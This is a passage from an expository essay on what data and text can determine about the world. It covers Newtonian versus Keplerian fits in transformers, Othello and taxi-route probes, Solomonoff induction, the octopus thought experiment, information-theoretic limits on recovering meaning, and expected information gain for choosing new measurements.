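
| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape and direction of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With many positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did in the seventeenth century. Two positions are too few for that, but they are enough for an approximate version of Newton's method:

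r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · (Δt)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star.

Newton's law predicts an elliptical path for a single planet, so the record gives no reason to prefer Newton's account to Kepler's. The two would make different predictions if a second heavy planet passed nearby. The network with the longer context predicted orbits better because fitting many points averages out noise, so choosing the model with the lowest error would have favoured Kepler's account. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu concludes that world models are not unique and suggests training on more varied tasks.

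Limiting the context to two positions worked partly because the problem was easier than the original. Every star in these simulations had the same pull, GM = 1, whereas Vafa and colleagues used stars of between 0.5 and 5 solar masses. The "force" here was also the force per unit of mass. Two positions show where a planet is and roughly how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its star attracts it, so a network would need at least three positions if the stars differed in mass. The table shows only that the network's activity contains information about the force, not that its predictions depend on it.

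### Board games and taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a transcript lists only the squares they chose. Earlier studies had decoded the positions of the discs from the internal activations of networks trained on such transcripts, which suggested that these networks had learned a model of the board.

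The researchers trained five types of network, and each one's top prediction for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time. On the probe, however, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same answer to transcripts that led to the same board, while a transformer not trained on any games scored 0.71. All five types tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

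Two such boards usually allow different moves later in the game, so they are not exactly tied. But at each step the training score measures how well the model predicts the next move, and confusing the two boards doesn't make that prediction worse.

The networks had learned more about the board than the probe scores suggest. After fine-tuning to judge which player had more discs, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. The probe's results also depend on its settings. With 500 examples in each invented dataset instead of 100, the transformer became much better at distinguishing boards but worse at giving the same board the same answer. Vafa and colleagues cite a separate 2024 analysis that found a "bag of heuristics" inside an Othello network, meaning many narrow rules that together produce good moves.

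Taxi routes gave a similar result. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and other colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map that best explained their routes contained streets that don't exist. When a network trained on the shortest routes had to detour at 1% of turns, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

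A network trained on random walks through the city coped with detours much better, probably because random walks supply the excitation that was missing from the best routes, as it was from the heating controller's log. Drivers who always take the best route leave little evidence of what happens after a wrong turn.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

A common proposal is to choose the simplest model that fits. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff made this precise by treating every hypothesis as a computer program that generates the data. A program that is L bits long gets a prior weight of

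2^(−L),

so each extra bit halves the weight. If programs A and B fit the record equally well, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = 2^(L_B − L_A).

Solomonoff induction halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length. If two programs fit the record equally well and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one is 1,024 times as probable, however long the record is. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* calls the method the closest thing yet to a recipe for finding truth, but warns that it would take too long to follow. No computer can carry it out exactly, because it requires considering every possible program.

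The length of a program depends on the programming language. If it takes c bits to write a translator between two languages, switching languages can change a program's weight by a factor of up to about 2^c. A long enough record outweighs this factor when two programs predict different data. If they predict exactly the same data, no record can outweigh it, so the choice of language can determine which program gets more weight.

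Solomonoff did prove that his method learns to predict well. For a sequence of ones and zeros from a process that a program of K bits can describe, the expected squared errors in its predicted probabilities add up to at most

(ln 2 / 2) · K,

even if the sequence never ends. The errors must therefore become small. But the theorem concerns further data from the same source. Two programs can predict a recorded sequence equally well and disagree about an action nobody took.

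A preference for simpler models can also lead to the wrong mechanism. A catchment with no underground leak is simpler to describe than one with a leak, but some catchments do leak. Preferring short programs is reliable only where the true mechanism tends to have a short description. That may be the case for the fundamental laws of physics, but program length is a weaker guide to which valley a particular river loses water to.

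Neural networks don't use Solomonoff's prior. Newton's law is very short, yet the transformer given 100 past positions represented ellipses better than forces.

### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates how far simplicity might take an ideal learner. In the story, humanity spends decades decoding a few images sent by aliens and works out the physics of their universe. The moral is that people use only a tiny part of the information their senses provide. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would consider general relativity a serious hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not the leading one.

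The computational physicist titotal disputes this in a long reply. Part of the disagreement is about what the claim means. A learner with Solomonoff's prior gives every computable theory some weight before it sees any frames, so relativity is among its candidates from the start. titotal takes the claim to mean that the frames would move Newton's or Einstein's theory close to the top of the ranking, which is more interesting and much harder to defend.

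The apple's motion helps very little. At 30 frames a second, its three heights satisfy

y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ = −g/30² ≈ −1.1 cm.

The footage gives one number, the acceleration, which is consistent with many laws. As titotal points out, the camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could exert a constant force on everything. The spaceship explanation is especially hard to rule out, because Einstein built general relativity on the idea that nobody in a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration.

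Under Newton's law, gravity also weakens with distance. Between two heights a metre apart, this changes the 1.1 cm by about 3 nanometres, which is too small to see when one pixel might cover a millimetre. The camera also couldn't detect two apples attracting each other. If they weigh 0.1 kg each and hang half a metre apart, their attraction moves each one about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times as hard as they pull on each other.

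Defenders of the claim reply that a photograph contains much more than the apple's position. An uncompressed colour image of 1,024 by 512 pixels takes up about 12.6 million bits, and the basic laws of physics might fit into a few thousand. Shadows suggest a three-dimensional world, while water drops and the coloured fringes around edges contain evidence about light. A good theory of light might then lead to relativity, as it did historically.

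However, the number of bits is the wrong measure, because a bit helps to choose between two theories only if they give it different probabilities. Yudkowsky accepts this limit too. Millions of bits about the pattern on an apple's skin may not favour any theory of gravity. The camera also discards most of the evidence about light. If we describe the light reaching a pixel by its strength at 31 wavelengths, the camera reduces those 31 numbers to three, which leaves a null space of at least 28 dimensions. It almost entirely removes the fine spectral lines that helped physicists discover quantum mechanics.

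titotal had a further surprise for readers. The essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, and the software that made them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. So at least some convincing pictures of apples don't depend on either theory. Defenders can answer that a real photograph contains physical traces that a rendered one lacks, or that the software must itself run in a universe with laws. The first reply is fair, but nobody has shown that those traces are enough to identify a theory of gravity.

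Even if the laws of physics are simple, the shortest program that reproduces the frames may not contain them, because it must also describe the camera, the apple and the planet. A cruder law that allows a shorter description of the scene could make the whole program shorter. If Newton's and Einstein's theories need the same description of the scene, only the lengths of the laws matter. titotal thinks Newton's is clearly shorter, while some defenders think Einstein's might be about as short for a mind fluent in the geometry of curved spaces. They disagree about which programming language to use, and the frames of the apple can't settle that.

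Yudkowsky makes a stronger argument in *Einstein's Speed*. Einstein developed general relativity with almost no new measurements of gravity, by asking what kind of law would fit the ones physicists already knew. This shows that a good prior can replace a lot of data. But Einstein's prior came from earlier evidence, including Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism and the finding that all objects fall at the same rate. A learner that has seen only three frames of a falling apple has no such evidence. Yudkowsky may well be right that people waste most of the information they receive, but the apple is a poor example because the frames contain hardly any information about which law of gravity is correct.

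### When different networks agree

If no single preference is trustworthy, agreement between many models might reveal the right one. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that large networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They compared which items each network represents as similar. For example, if a vision network places a photograph of a beach close to one of a harbour, a language network may place their captions close together too. The similarities in more capable language models matched those in vision models more closely.

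The agreement was still limited. The highest score was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means the networks chose exactly the same neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with a lot of noise or whether large differences remain. Their mathematical argument for convergence also assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about the underlying events, so it excludes the ties that arise when a measurement discards some of that information.

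Networks can agree because they learn from overlapping data and most use similar architectures and optimisers, rather than because they are right. All five types of network trained on Othello tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, so they converged on a model less detailed than the real board. The close agreement about plants' share of evaporation also came from shared bias, not from the data.

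Agreement between networks trained on different kinds of data is better evidence, because one kind may include what the other leaves out. A caption can name the city in a photograph that shows only a beach. But people usually write captions about what they can see, so photographs and captions often omit the same things, such as the weight of a closed suitcase. If every network estimates that weight from the suitcase's size, they will all underestimate the weight of one full of books.

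## What text can and cannot settle about the world

A caption may leave out the weight of a suitcase, but an airline's baggage record includes it because someone put the suitcase on a scale. Unlike a sensor, which records whatever reaches it, writers choose what to record. They also take measurements, try things out and explain the results to one another. They tend to describe events by their causes, as Lange and Kording (2025) point out in *Causality in the human niche*. A physicist could describe a broken vase in terms of stress and spreading cracks, but most people would say that the cat knocked it off the shelf.

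A sentence can therefore answer a question that a log leaves open, because it can report the result of an intervention that the reader never made. The factory log could not show whether the pump controlled the valve. Suppose a maintenance report states that engineers started the pump by hand 100 times and found the valve open 52 times. If the pump controlled the valve, we would expect the valve to be open about 80 times, so the report practically rules this out.

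Text can also mislead because writers select what to mention. Suppose 2 sheep in 1,000 are black, and writers mention a black sheep's colour half the time but a white sheep's only once in 1,000 times. Every 1,000 sheep then produce about one mention of each colour. A region where half the sheep are black, and writers mention both colours equally often, would produce the same proportions. A learner that only counts mentions can't tell the two regions apart, however much text it reads, but a farm census could.

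Vague wording also makes situations hard to tell apart. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can write similar sentences about many different situations, so more text alone may not reveal which one a writer was describing.

### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Its small talk is convincing, but when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

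The argument runs as follows:

1. Text provides only form, meaning the marks or sounds themselves.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, such as what the speaker intends to communicate about the world.
3. Form alone does not determine this relation.
4. Therefore no system can learn meaning from form alone.

Some critics object to the definition of meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts that the argument works under some mainstream definitions but not all. The philosopher Gottlob Frege, for example, distinguished an expression's reference (the thing it picks out) from its sense (the way it presents that thing). "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models may capture something like sense even if they lack reference.

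Other critics doubt that form carries so little information about the world. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the octopus argument is strongest if a representation can be about something only through causal contact or information from outside. A representation might instead be about something because the two share a structure, as a map and a city do.

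Bender and Koller also described a learner that has a large body of text and a large collection of photographs, but nothing connecting the two. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) replies that the learner could match words to pictures if the similarities between words resemble the similarities between pictures. It found enough resemblance between language and vision models to call the thought experiment misleading. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from evidence that networks trained on different kinds of data partly converge.

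Even when text shares structure with the world, several interpretations can fit it equally well. For example, a table of distances between towns doesn't show which way is north. Observing one landmark independently of the table would remove some of this ambiguity. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of teaching materials, asks students whether the octopus, which intercepts messages between two people, has such landmarks. It can feel the tides and see when it is dark, so it might notice which words appear in messages at those times. The materials add that without a preference for simple theories, the octopus would have a practically endless number of possible explanations of what the two people were discussing.

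The bear example is a poor test of what text can settle, because the octopus had only two people's conversation to learn from. If B had once typed out a survival manual, the octopus could have sent A the chapter on bears, and A could have followed it whether or not the octopus understood it. The missing connection between words and things would matter more if the octopus had to carry out the advice itself, for example by picking up a stick.

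### A ceiling on recovering what a speaker meant

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, prove a theorem about part of this dispute. They ask how often anyone could work out a speaker's intended meaning M from the utterance U without the context C. The context is everything else the speaker and listener share, such as who is speaking and what was said before.

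They measure the uncertainty that remains after reading the utterance by its conditional entropy,

H(M | U) = −Σ P(m, u) log₂ P(m | u),

where the sum runs over all meanings m and utterances u. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The total splits into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who knows the context, and I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the context removes.

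Suppose a café that sells five drinks receives the message "The usual, please." The message alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about which drink the customer wants. The staff know who sent it and what that person always orders, so they have no uncertainty. H(M | U, C) is therefore 0, and I(M; C | U) is 1 bit.

If there are |M| possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance satisfies

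p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1),

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The result follows from Fano's inequality, a standard theorem in information theory. For the café, log₂(5 − 1) = 2, so the condition becomes

p ≤ ½ + ½H₂(p).

The largest p that satisfies this is about 0.83, so nobody who sees only the message can pick the right drink more than about 83% of the time. This limit applies even to a perfect learner with unlimited text, because it depends only on how customers use the message.

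The best guess reaches this ceiling if 83% of the customers want tea and the rest divide evenly among the other four drinks. If half want tea and half want coffee, the message also leaves one bit of uncertainty, but the best guess is right only half the time. The theorem gives an upper limit on accuracy, and the best achievable accuracy may be much lower.

Cheng and Cotterell extend the result to continuous meanings, such as colours, by counting a guess as correct if it is within a distance ε of the truth. They choose reference meanings at least 2ε apart and argue that any correct guess must also identify the reference meaning nearest to the truth. This step can fail. If the reference points are 0 and 1 and ε = 0.5, a guess of 0.51 counts as correct when the true value is 0.49, but the guess is nearest to 1 and the true value is nearest to 0. The ceiling for continuous meanings is therefore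 less well established than the one for a fixed list.

### Invented languages, missing pronouns and colours

The first experiments used artificial languages in which the utterance and context together always determined the meaning. Six of the languages had 10 meanings, 10 contexts and 15 utterances. In one of these, the utterance alone gave no information about the meaning, in another it fully determined the meaning, and the rest fell in between. Cheng and Cotterell trained small networks to guess the meaning from the utterance alone. The best accuracy rose as the utterances became more informative and never exceeded the ceiling. Eight languages with continuous meanings gave similar results.

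The next test used about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can omit a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, so a line that literally reads "Have chewing gum?" can mean "Do you have chewing gum?" About 20% of the lines omitted the pronoun. The researchers fed the lines to six models, three trained on text alone and three on text and images. They then trained networks to infer the intended pronoun from the models' internal activity.

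The calculated ceiling was about 93%. A simple rule that copied the pronoun if there was one, and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85% of the time. None of the models did much better. Training on images helped little here, probably because the models still saw only the subtitles and not the scene.

These results are consistent with the theorem, but they don't show that the ceiling limited the models' scores. If the simple rule was right whenever the pronoun was present, it recovered about a quarter of the missing pronouns. A score of 93% would have required recovering about two-thirds. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell expect stronger models to come closer to the ceiling.

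In the last test, a speaker and a listener had looked at the same three colour chips, and the speaker had described one. "Darkish red" may be enough to identify one of three chips without specifying an exact shade. The researchers used 38,975 successful rounds to calculate a ceiling of 70% for recovering the colour to within ε = 0.2, and all six models scored below it.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. According to Cheng and Cotterell's summary, it proves that for some languages, no learner can determine from text alone whether two expressions always denote the same thing.

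### Facts that many writers repeat

Neither theorem limits what a learner can find out about the world from many texts. Cheng and Cotterell's theorem is about what one person meant by one utterance. "The usual, please" does not by itself reveal the sender's favourite drink, but a review of the café might mention it. Many texts state that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and a reader can learn this without knowing what prompted each writer to say so.

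Repetition can also compensate for unreliable sentences. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each text about it is right 83% of the time. One text in favour makes the odds that the claim is true about 5 to 1. Three texts in favour raise the odds to more than 100 to 1 if their errors are independent. If two of the writers copied the third, the odds remain 5 to 1. Large collections of text contain a lot of copying, so a count of agreeing pages can greatly overstate the evidence.

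### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

The causal hierarchy theorem limits what observations can determine about interventions, but text also contains reports of interventions. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) stress that data from an experiment remain interventional when someone else reads about them. They asked whether a system could learn to experiment by studying records of an expert's experiments.

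The simulated worlds had five variables, A to E, and the connections between them changed from one episode to the next. An expert first set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A network learned to imitate the expert from recordings, without acting during training.

In all the recordings, D had no effect on E. The network then acted in new worlds where D had a strong effect on E. It performed the experiments, found the connection and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, including rules based on correlations.

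The network had learned a method of finding causes that worked for a connection absent from its training data. A learner with this method could find out how the factory is wired by starting the pump and watching the valve, but only if it had access to the factory.

Explanations in the training data can also determine which rule a network learns when the rest of the data fits several. In another experiment, the object that earned a reward always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the record did not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape, and those trained with explanations about texture chose by texture. Because the objects and rewards were compatible with either rule, the networks would presumably have followed a false explanation too.

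Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They gave it four written examples of experiments in which the important feature was, say, colour or shape. Chinchilla could then experiment successfully when texture was the important feature, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. All these tests involved small worlds with few possible experiments and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that learning from records is as good as learning by acting.

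### Does predicting words reveal causes?

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, makes the broader claim that language models learn causal structure through ordinary next-word prediction. The argument starts from the method of difference, an old principle of experimental science. If two cases are alike except for one circumstance, and their outcomes differ, that circumstance caused the difference.

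For a language model, the circumstances are the words so far and the outcome is the next word. "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it" usually continues with "broke". Replacing "stone floor" with "pillow" makes "broke" much less likely, but replacing "she" with "he" changes little. By training on an enormous variety of text, the model learns which words make a difference. Pietsch argues that the resulting structure represents relationships in the world if the training texts are suitably chosen.

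That condition is hard to meet because a different word in a text usually comes with a different situation, whereas an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. In an example from Lange and Kording, students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Replacing "finished quickly" with "finished slowly" in a text about these students would lower the expected grade, because quick students often have more aptitude. That doesn't mean struggling students should hurry.

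Text can correct this mistake if it also contains a teacher's explanation or the results of a trial in which students spent more time on their work. Pietsch's account helps explain how a model might absorb such statements, but it does not show that word prediction alone can separate causes from correlations when no writer has done so.

### How common are things?

A model that learned the world's correlations from text should be able to estimate how common things are. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested this with ten sources of US data on subjects such as health, income, education and crime. They devised 169 tasks, such as estimating how many people of a given age have used marijuana. The answer depended on one characteristic in 75 tasks and on two to five in the other 94.

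The researchers asked the model questions in two ways. In the first, they asked whether a particular kind of person had, for example, used marijuana, and took the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its estimate. In the second, they asked for the probability directly. A score of 100 means the answers were statistically indistinguishable from the data, and a score of 0 means they were no better than an uninformed guess.

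| Type of question | Best average score, one characteristic | Best average score, two to five characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 22 | 17 |
| Asking for the probability | 41 | 33 |

The scoring is strict. If 10% of a group has diabetes, always answering "no" amounts to an estimate of 0%, which is off by 10 percentage points, so an error of 10 points or more scores zero. An estimate of 15% scores 50, and an estimate of 25% scores zero. Under the yes-or-no method, someone who knows that the rate is 10% would also score zero, because the sensible answer is "no" every time, so the second row of the table is the fairer measure.

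Even so, the results were poor. On 63 of the harder tasks, Plečko and colleagues calculated that a method that always gave the overall average, regardless of the person's characteristics, would score 46. They note that using this method as the zero point would have reduced every model's score to almost nothing.

The answers may still be in text, since the surveys are public and some of the agencies publish the relevant tables on their websites. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 11 of the tasks, both with and without web search. At least some of the failures therefore seem to come from how models find and use information, rather than from recorded data that fits several answers equally well. The newest models in the study, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, are far behind the models of late 2026, so the scores may be a poor guide to current systems.

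Plečko and colleagues also argue that a model with the wrong correlations cannot guarantee correct causal conclusions. This is true if the model has to calculate the effect of an action from those correlations. But a model can also learn an effect directly from a report of a trial, without having learned how many people in each age group have the disease.

### Maps and dates inside language models

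Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for knowledge of the world inside the Llama-2 models, which were trained on text. They recorded the models' internal activity for the names of about 40,000 places, then fitted a probe, a simple formula for predicting a known quantity from that activity. The probe predicted latitude and longitude for names not used in fitting it, with an R² of 0.91 in the largest model. A similar probe predicted the year in which historical figures died with an R² of 0.84. For places within New York City, the R² was only 0.36.

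A good map can come from the probe instead of the model. If the model's activity shows only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's average position from the places used to fit it, then put every new place at its country's average. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving one country at a time out of the data used to fit the probe. Predictions for the missing country were clearly worse but still better than chance. The probe tended to put the country in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right position. They considered this weak evidence that the map comes from the model.

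Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which are lists of numbers, fixed for each word, that summarise which other words tend to appear near it. No network processes the name. For names with several words, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words. Barenholtz also used vectors for particular Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places or people with the same name.

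| What the probe reads | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the name's word vectors | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Vector for the Wikipedia entry | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Activity in the smallest Llama-2 | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The vectors contain clues to where places are. For example, words with British spellings tend to be closer to the names of eastern places, and the names of American universities tend to be closer to those of western ones. Llama-2 located places much more precisely, but most of its advantage in R² came from putting them in the right country. Always guessing the average position of the correct country gives an R² of about 0.96, which is higher than Llama-2's. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position of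 the left-out places.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word counts produce such maps. Number the months i = 1 to 12, and suppose that how often two months appear near each other depends only on the time between them. Word-vector methods keep the strongest patterns in the table of these counts. For a table with this symmetry, the patterns are sine and cosine waves, so the two main coordinates of month i are proportional to

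cos(2πi/12) and sin(2πi/12),

which places the months around a circle. Years form a curved line in the same way, and places spread out into a map. The circle largely survived when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

These findings weaken the claim that a successful probe reveals an internal model of the world. They also show how much text can determine about the world, since the distances between real places affect which words people write together. Dates also affect word choice. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found that one model's representations put a set of Conservative speeches in nearly chronological order, with a rank correlation of 0.87, though changes in grammar over time may explain part of this.

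A probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Gurnee and Tegmark found some evidence that it does: when they fixed the activity of a single neuron at different levels, Llama-2 changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. They acknowledge that a map of places and dates is not yet a model of causes and change. A planner couldn't use the coordinates of every town on the Nile to predict what happens downstream when someone closes a dam.

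### Proofs and measurements

A text can contain everything needed to answer a mathematical question. The usual axioms fit on a page, and any statement that follows from them has a finite proof. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but a computer can check every step of a fully formal proof.

AI systems have become very good at proving mathematical statements. In late 2026 they proved several well-known conjectures that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software confirmed some of the proofs. The proofs required no new measurements, because the axioms and definitions already determined the answers.

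Texts about similar lakes might support a reasonable range for the number of trout in a lake that nobody has surveyed, but exactly the same texts could exist whether the lake held 2,000 trout or 5,000. A better reasoner could not tell which number was right, and no proof checker could reject the wrong one. If everyone who had written about the lake shared the same mistaken guess, their texts might contain nothing to correct it. Success in proving theorems is therefore weak evidence that a model can answer such questions.

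The contrast has exceptions on both sides. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, so in mathematics too, two incompatible answers can fit equally well. Some empirical questions need only reasoning, because existing measurements already determine the answer. If one document reports that two amplifiers in series multiply a signal by 6, and another reports that the second amplifier multiplies it by 3, the first amplifier must multiply it by 2. A model that reasons well may find many such answers by combining measurements from across the scientific literature.

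Even complete information can be hard to use. Alaswad and colleagues described a game entirely in ordinary language and converted its rules into a simulator. Programs that practised in the simulator won about 79% of their games, while language models that played from the text won 11%. The text determined how the game worked, so the language models lost for other reasons, such as losing track of the state of play.

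Current frontier models learn from images, people's judgements of their answers and the results of their own actions in software, as well as from text. Images can show things that writers leave out. Cheng and Cotterell note that human feedback adds information about whether an answer was what someone wanted. A model can also intervene on a program by changing one line, running it again and seeing whether the error disappears. This can settle questions about the program that reading alone would not. The number of trout in the lake remains undetermined, because it does not affect the result of any program the model can run.

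## Which new data would separate the remaining models

When several models fit the recorded data equally well, telling them apart usually requires new data. The best data to collect are those for which the models' predictions differ most, relative to the noise.

The models z′ = 0.9z + 0.5u and z′ = 0.7z + 0.25u both fit the log of the room's temperature controller. Here z is the number of degrees above the target and u is the machine's setting. When the room is one degree too warm, the two predictions differ by |0.2 + 0.25u|. The difference is zero at u = −0.8, the setting the old controller always used at that temperature. It is 0.2 with the machine off (u = 0) and 0.45 at u = 1.

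If each reading has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the strength of the evidence is proportional to the number of readings times (gap/noise)². The squared ratio is 4 at u = 0 and about 20 at u = 1, so one reading at u = 1 separates the models about as well as five at u = 0. Readings at u = −0.8 cannot separate them, however many are taken.

### Expected information gain

With more than two models, or results that are not single numbers, we need a more general measure than the gap. The usual one is expected information gain, which *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956:

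EIG(x) = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | x, y)].

Here x is a possible experiment, θ is the unknown model and y is the result. H(θ) is the entropy of our current beliefs, −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ), which is one bit for two equally likely models. H(θ | x, y) is the entropy after running x and seeing y. We don't know y in advance, so E_y averages over all possible results, weighting each by its probability under our current beliefs about the models.

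An equivalent formula is

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − E_θ[H(y | x, θ)].

Information gain is the total uncertainty about the result minus the part that would remain even if we knew the right model. A fair coin toss is unpredictable, but its information gain is zero because every model predicts the same odds.

For the two models of the room, starting from equal odds, one reading at z = 1 gives:

| Setting u | Gap between predictions | Expected information gain |
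|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.49 bits |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.95 bits |

The last row is less than five times the one above it because choosing between two models can never take more than one bit.

The calculation's reliability depends on which candidate models it includes. With only the ten networks that differed in their random seed, measuring plants' share of evaporation would look nearly pointless, because those networks gave very similar estimates of it. Using the ten networks trained to disagree would show that the share is well worth measuring.

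### What each kind of data can settle

| New data | Ties they can break | Ties they leave |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same | Near ties | Exact ties |
| A new measured quantity | Models that differ in something the record left out | Models that also agree about the new quantity |
| The same measurements in new settings | Patterns peculiar to one place or period | Patterns common to every setting sampled |
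| More varied actions | Confusion between the effect of an action and that of the state | The effects of actions nobody tries |
| Deliberate interventions | Confusion between causes and correlations | The effects of setting variables that nobody has set |

Collecting more of the same kind of data is often the cheapest option, and it can keep helping for a long time. *OpenNWM* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a moving robot's camera will see. Quadrupling the unlabelled training video while keeping the number of action labels fixed reduced the visual difference between predicted and real frames by 6%. That score compares predictions with recorded journeys, so it doesn't test actions that the recorded robots would never have taken.

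Measuring a new quantity can separate models that decades of the old measurements would not. For example, chloride could show whether the catchment leaks underground. Rain contains a little chloride, which stays behind when water evaporates. If 600 mm of the 1,000 mm of rain evaporates and none leaks away, the chloride ends up in the remaining 400 mm, so the river should be 2.5 times as salty as the rain. If 450 mm evaporates and 150 mm leaks away, the chloride is spread over 550 mm, so the river should be 1.8 times as salty. A few years of water samples could distinguish the two cases, provided road salt and rocks don't add chloride.

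Isotopes can similarly divide evapotranspiration into its parts. Water molecules with heavier forms of oxygen or hydrogen evaporate from soil less readily, so the vapour from soil contains relatively few of them. Water that passes through a plant leaves it, averaged over a day or so, with roughly the composition it had in the soil. If δ measures the heavy-isotope content of each kind of vapour, and we ignore rain that evaporates from leaves, the plants' share is

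(δ_total − δ_soil) / (δ_plants − δ_soil).

With values of −13, −28 and −8 parts per thousand for the total, soil and plants, the plants' share is 15/20, or 75%. The value for soil vapour is hard to measure. If it is anywhere from −32 to −24, the plants' share is between 69% and 79%.

Isotope data from lakes ruled out many possible values for plants' share of the water that returns to the air from land, but also introduced new unknowns. In 2013 Scott Jasechko and colleagues used the data to estimate that plants release 80% to 90% of this water. Miriam Coenders-Gerrits and colleagues repeated the calculation with other plausible inputs and got 35% to 80%.

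Data from new settings helps when the original setting never varied in the way needed to tell the models apart. A flood larger than any in one river's record may resemble floods on other rivers, which is one reason Frederik Kratzert and colleagues advised hydrologists in 2024 never to train an LSTM on a single catchment. But the LSTM trained on 531 American catchments still exaggerated the effect of warming. Adding more catchments where warm seasons are sunny would not help it separate the effect of heat from that of sunlight.

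### Adding actions to video

*OpenWAM* (2026) notes that robot recordings include the robot's commands but cover few environments, while video from cameras worn by people covers many environments but contains no robot commands.

A common solution is to train on a lot of video first and add recorded actions later. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes how V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video before its developers trained a predictor on a small amount of robot data. The resulting system could move objects with a robot arm by planning towards a picture of the goal. The network learns how scenes usually change from the video, and learns which commands go with those changes from the robot data.

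Systems from 2026 differ in the data they train on. RoboJEPA keeps the video network but replaces the small robot dataset with a large set of demonstrations from many types of robot. In *OneLA* (2026), about 13% of the samples used to train the world model have real action labels, and the rest use actions inferred from pairs of frames. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) reports that pretraining on robot video without action labels improved later control, and that longer training without this step did not match that improvement within the researchers' budget.

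The recorded actions also have to vary, or the model may learn to ignore them. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) warns that adding failures to an expert's recordings may not be enough, because a robot makes different mistakes at each stage of learning. The paper argues for actively choosing data that covers many combinations of state and action.

The amount of labelled data needed depends on how far the robot must generalise. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained an inverse model to infer a gripper's movements, using 9,637 hours of robot recordings with actions. The model then inferred the movements in recorded videos of unseen tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. When the robot carried out these movements, it completed 57% of the tasks, compared with 72% when it replayed the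 original actions.

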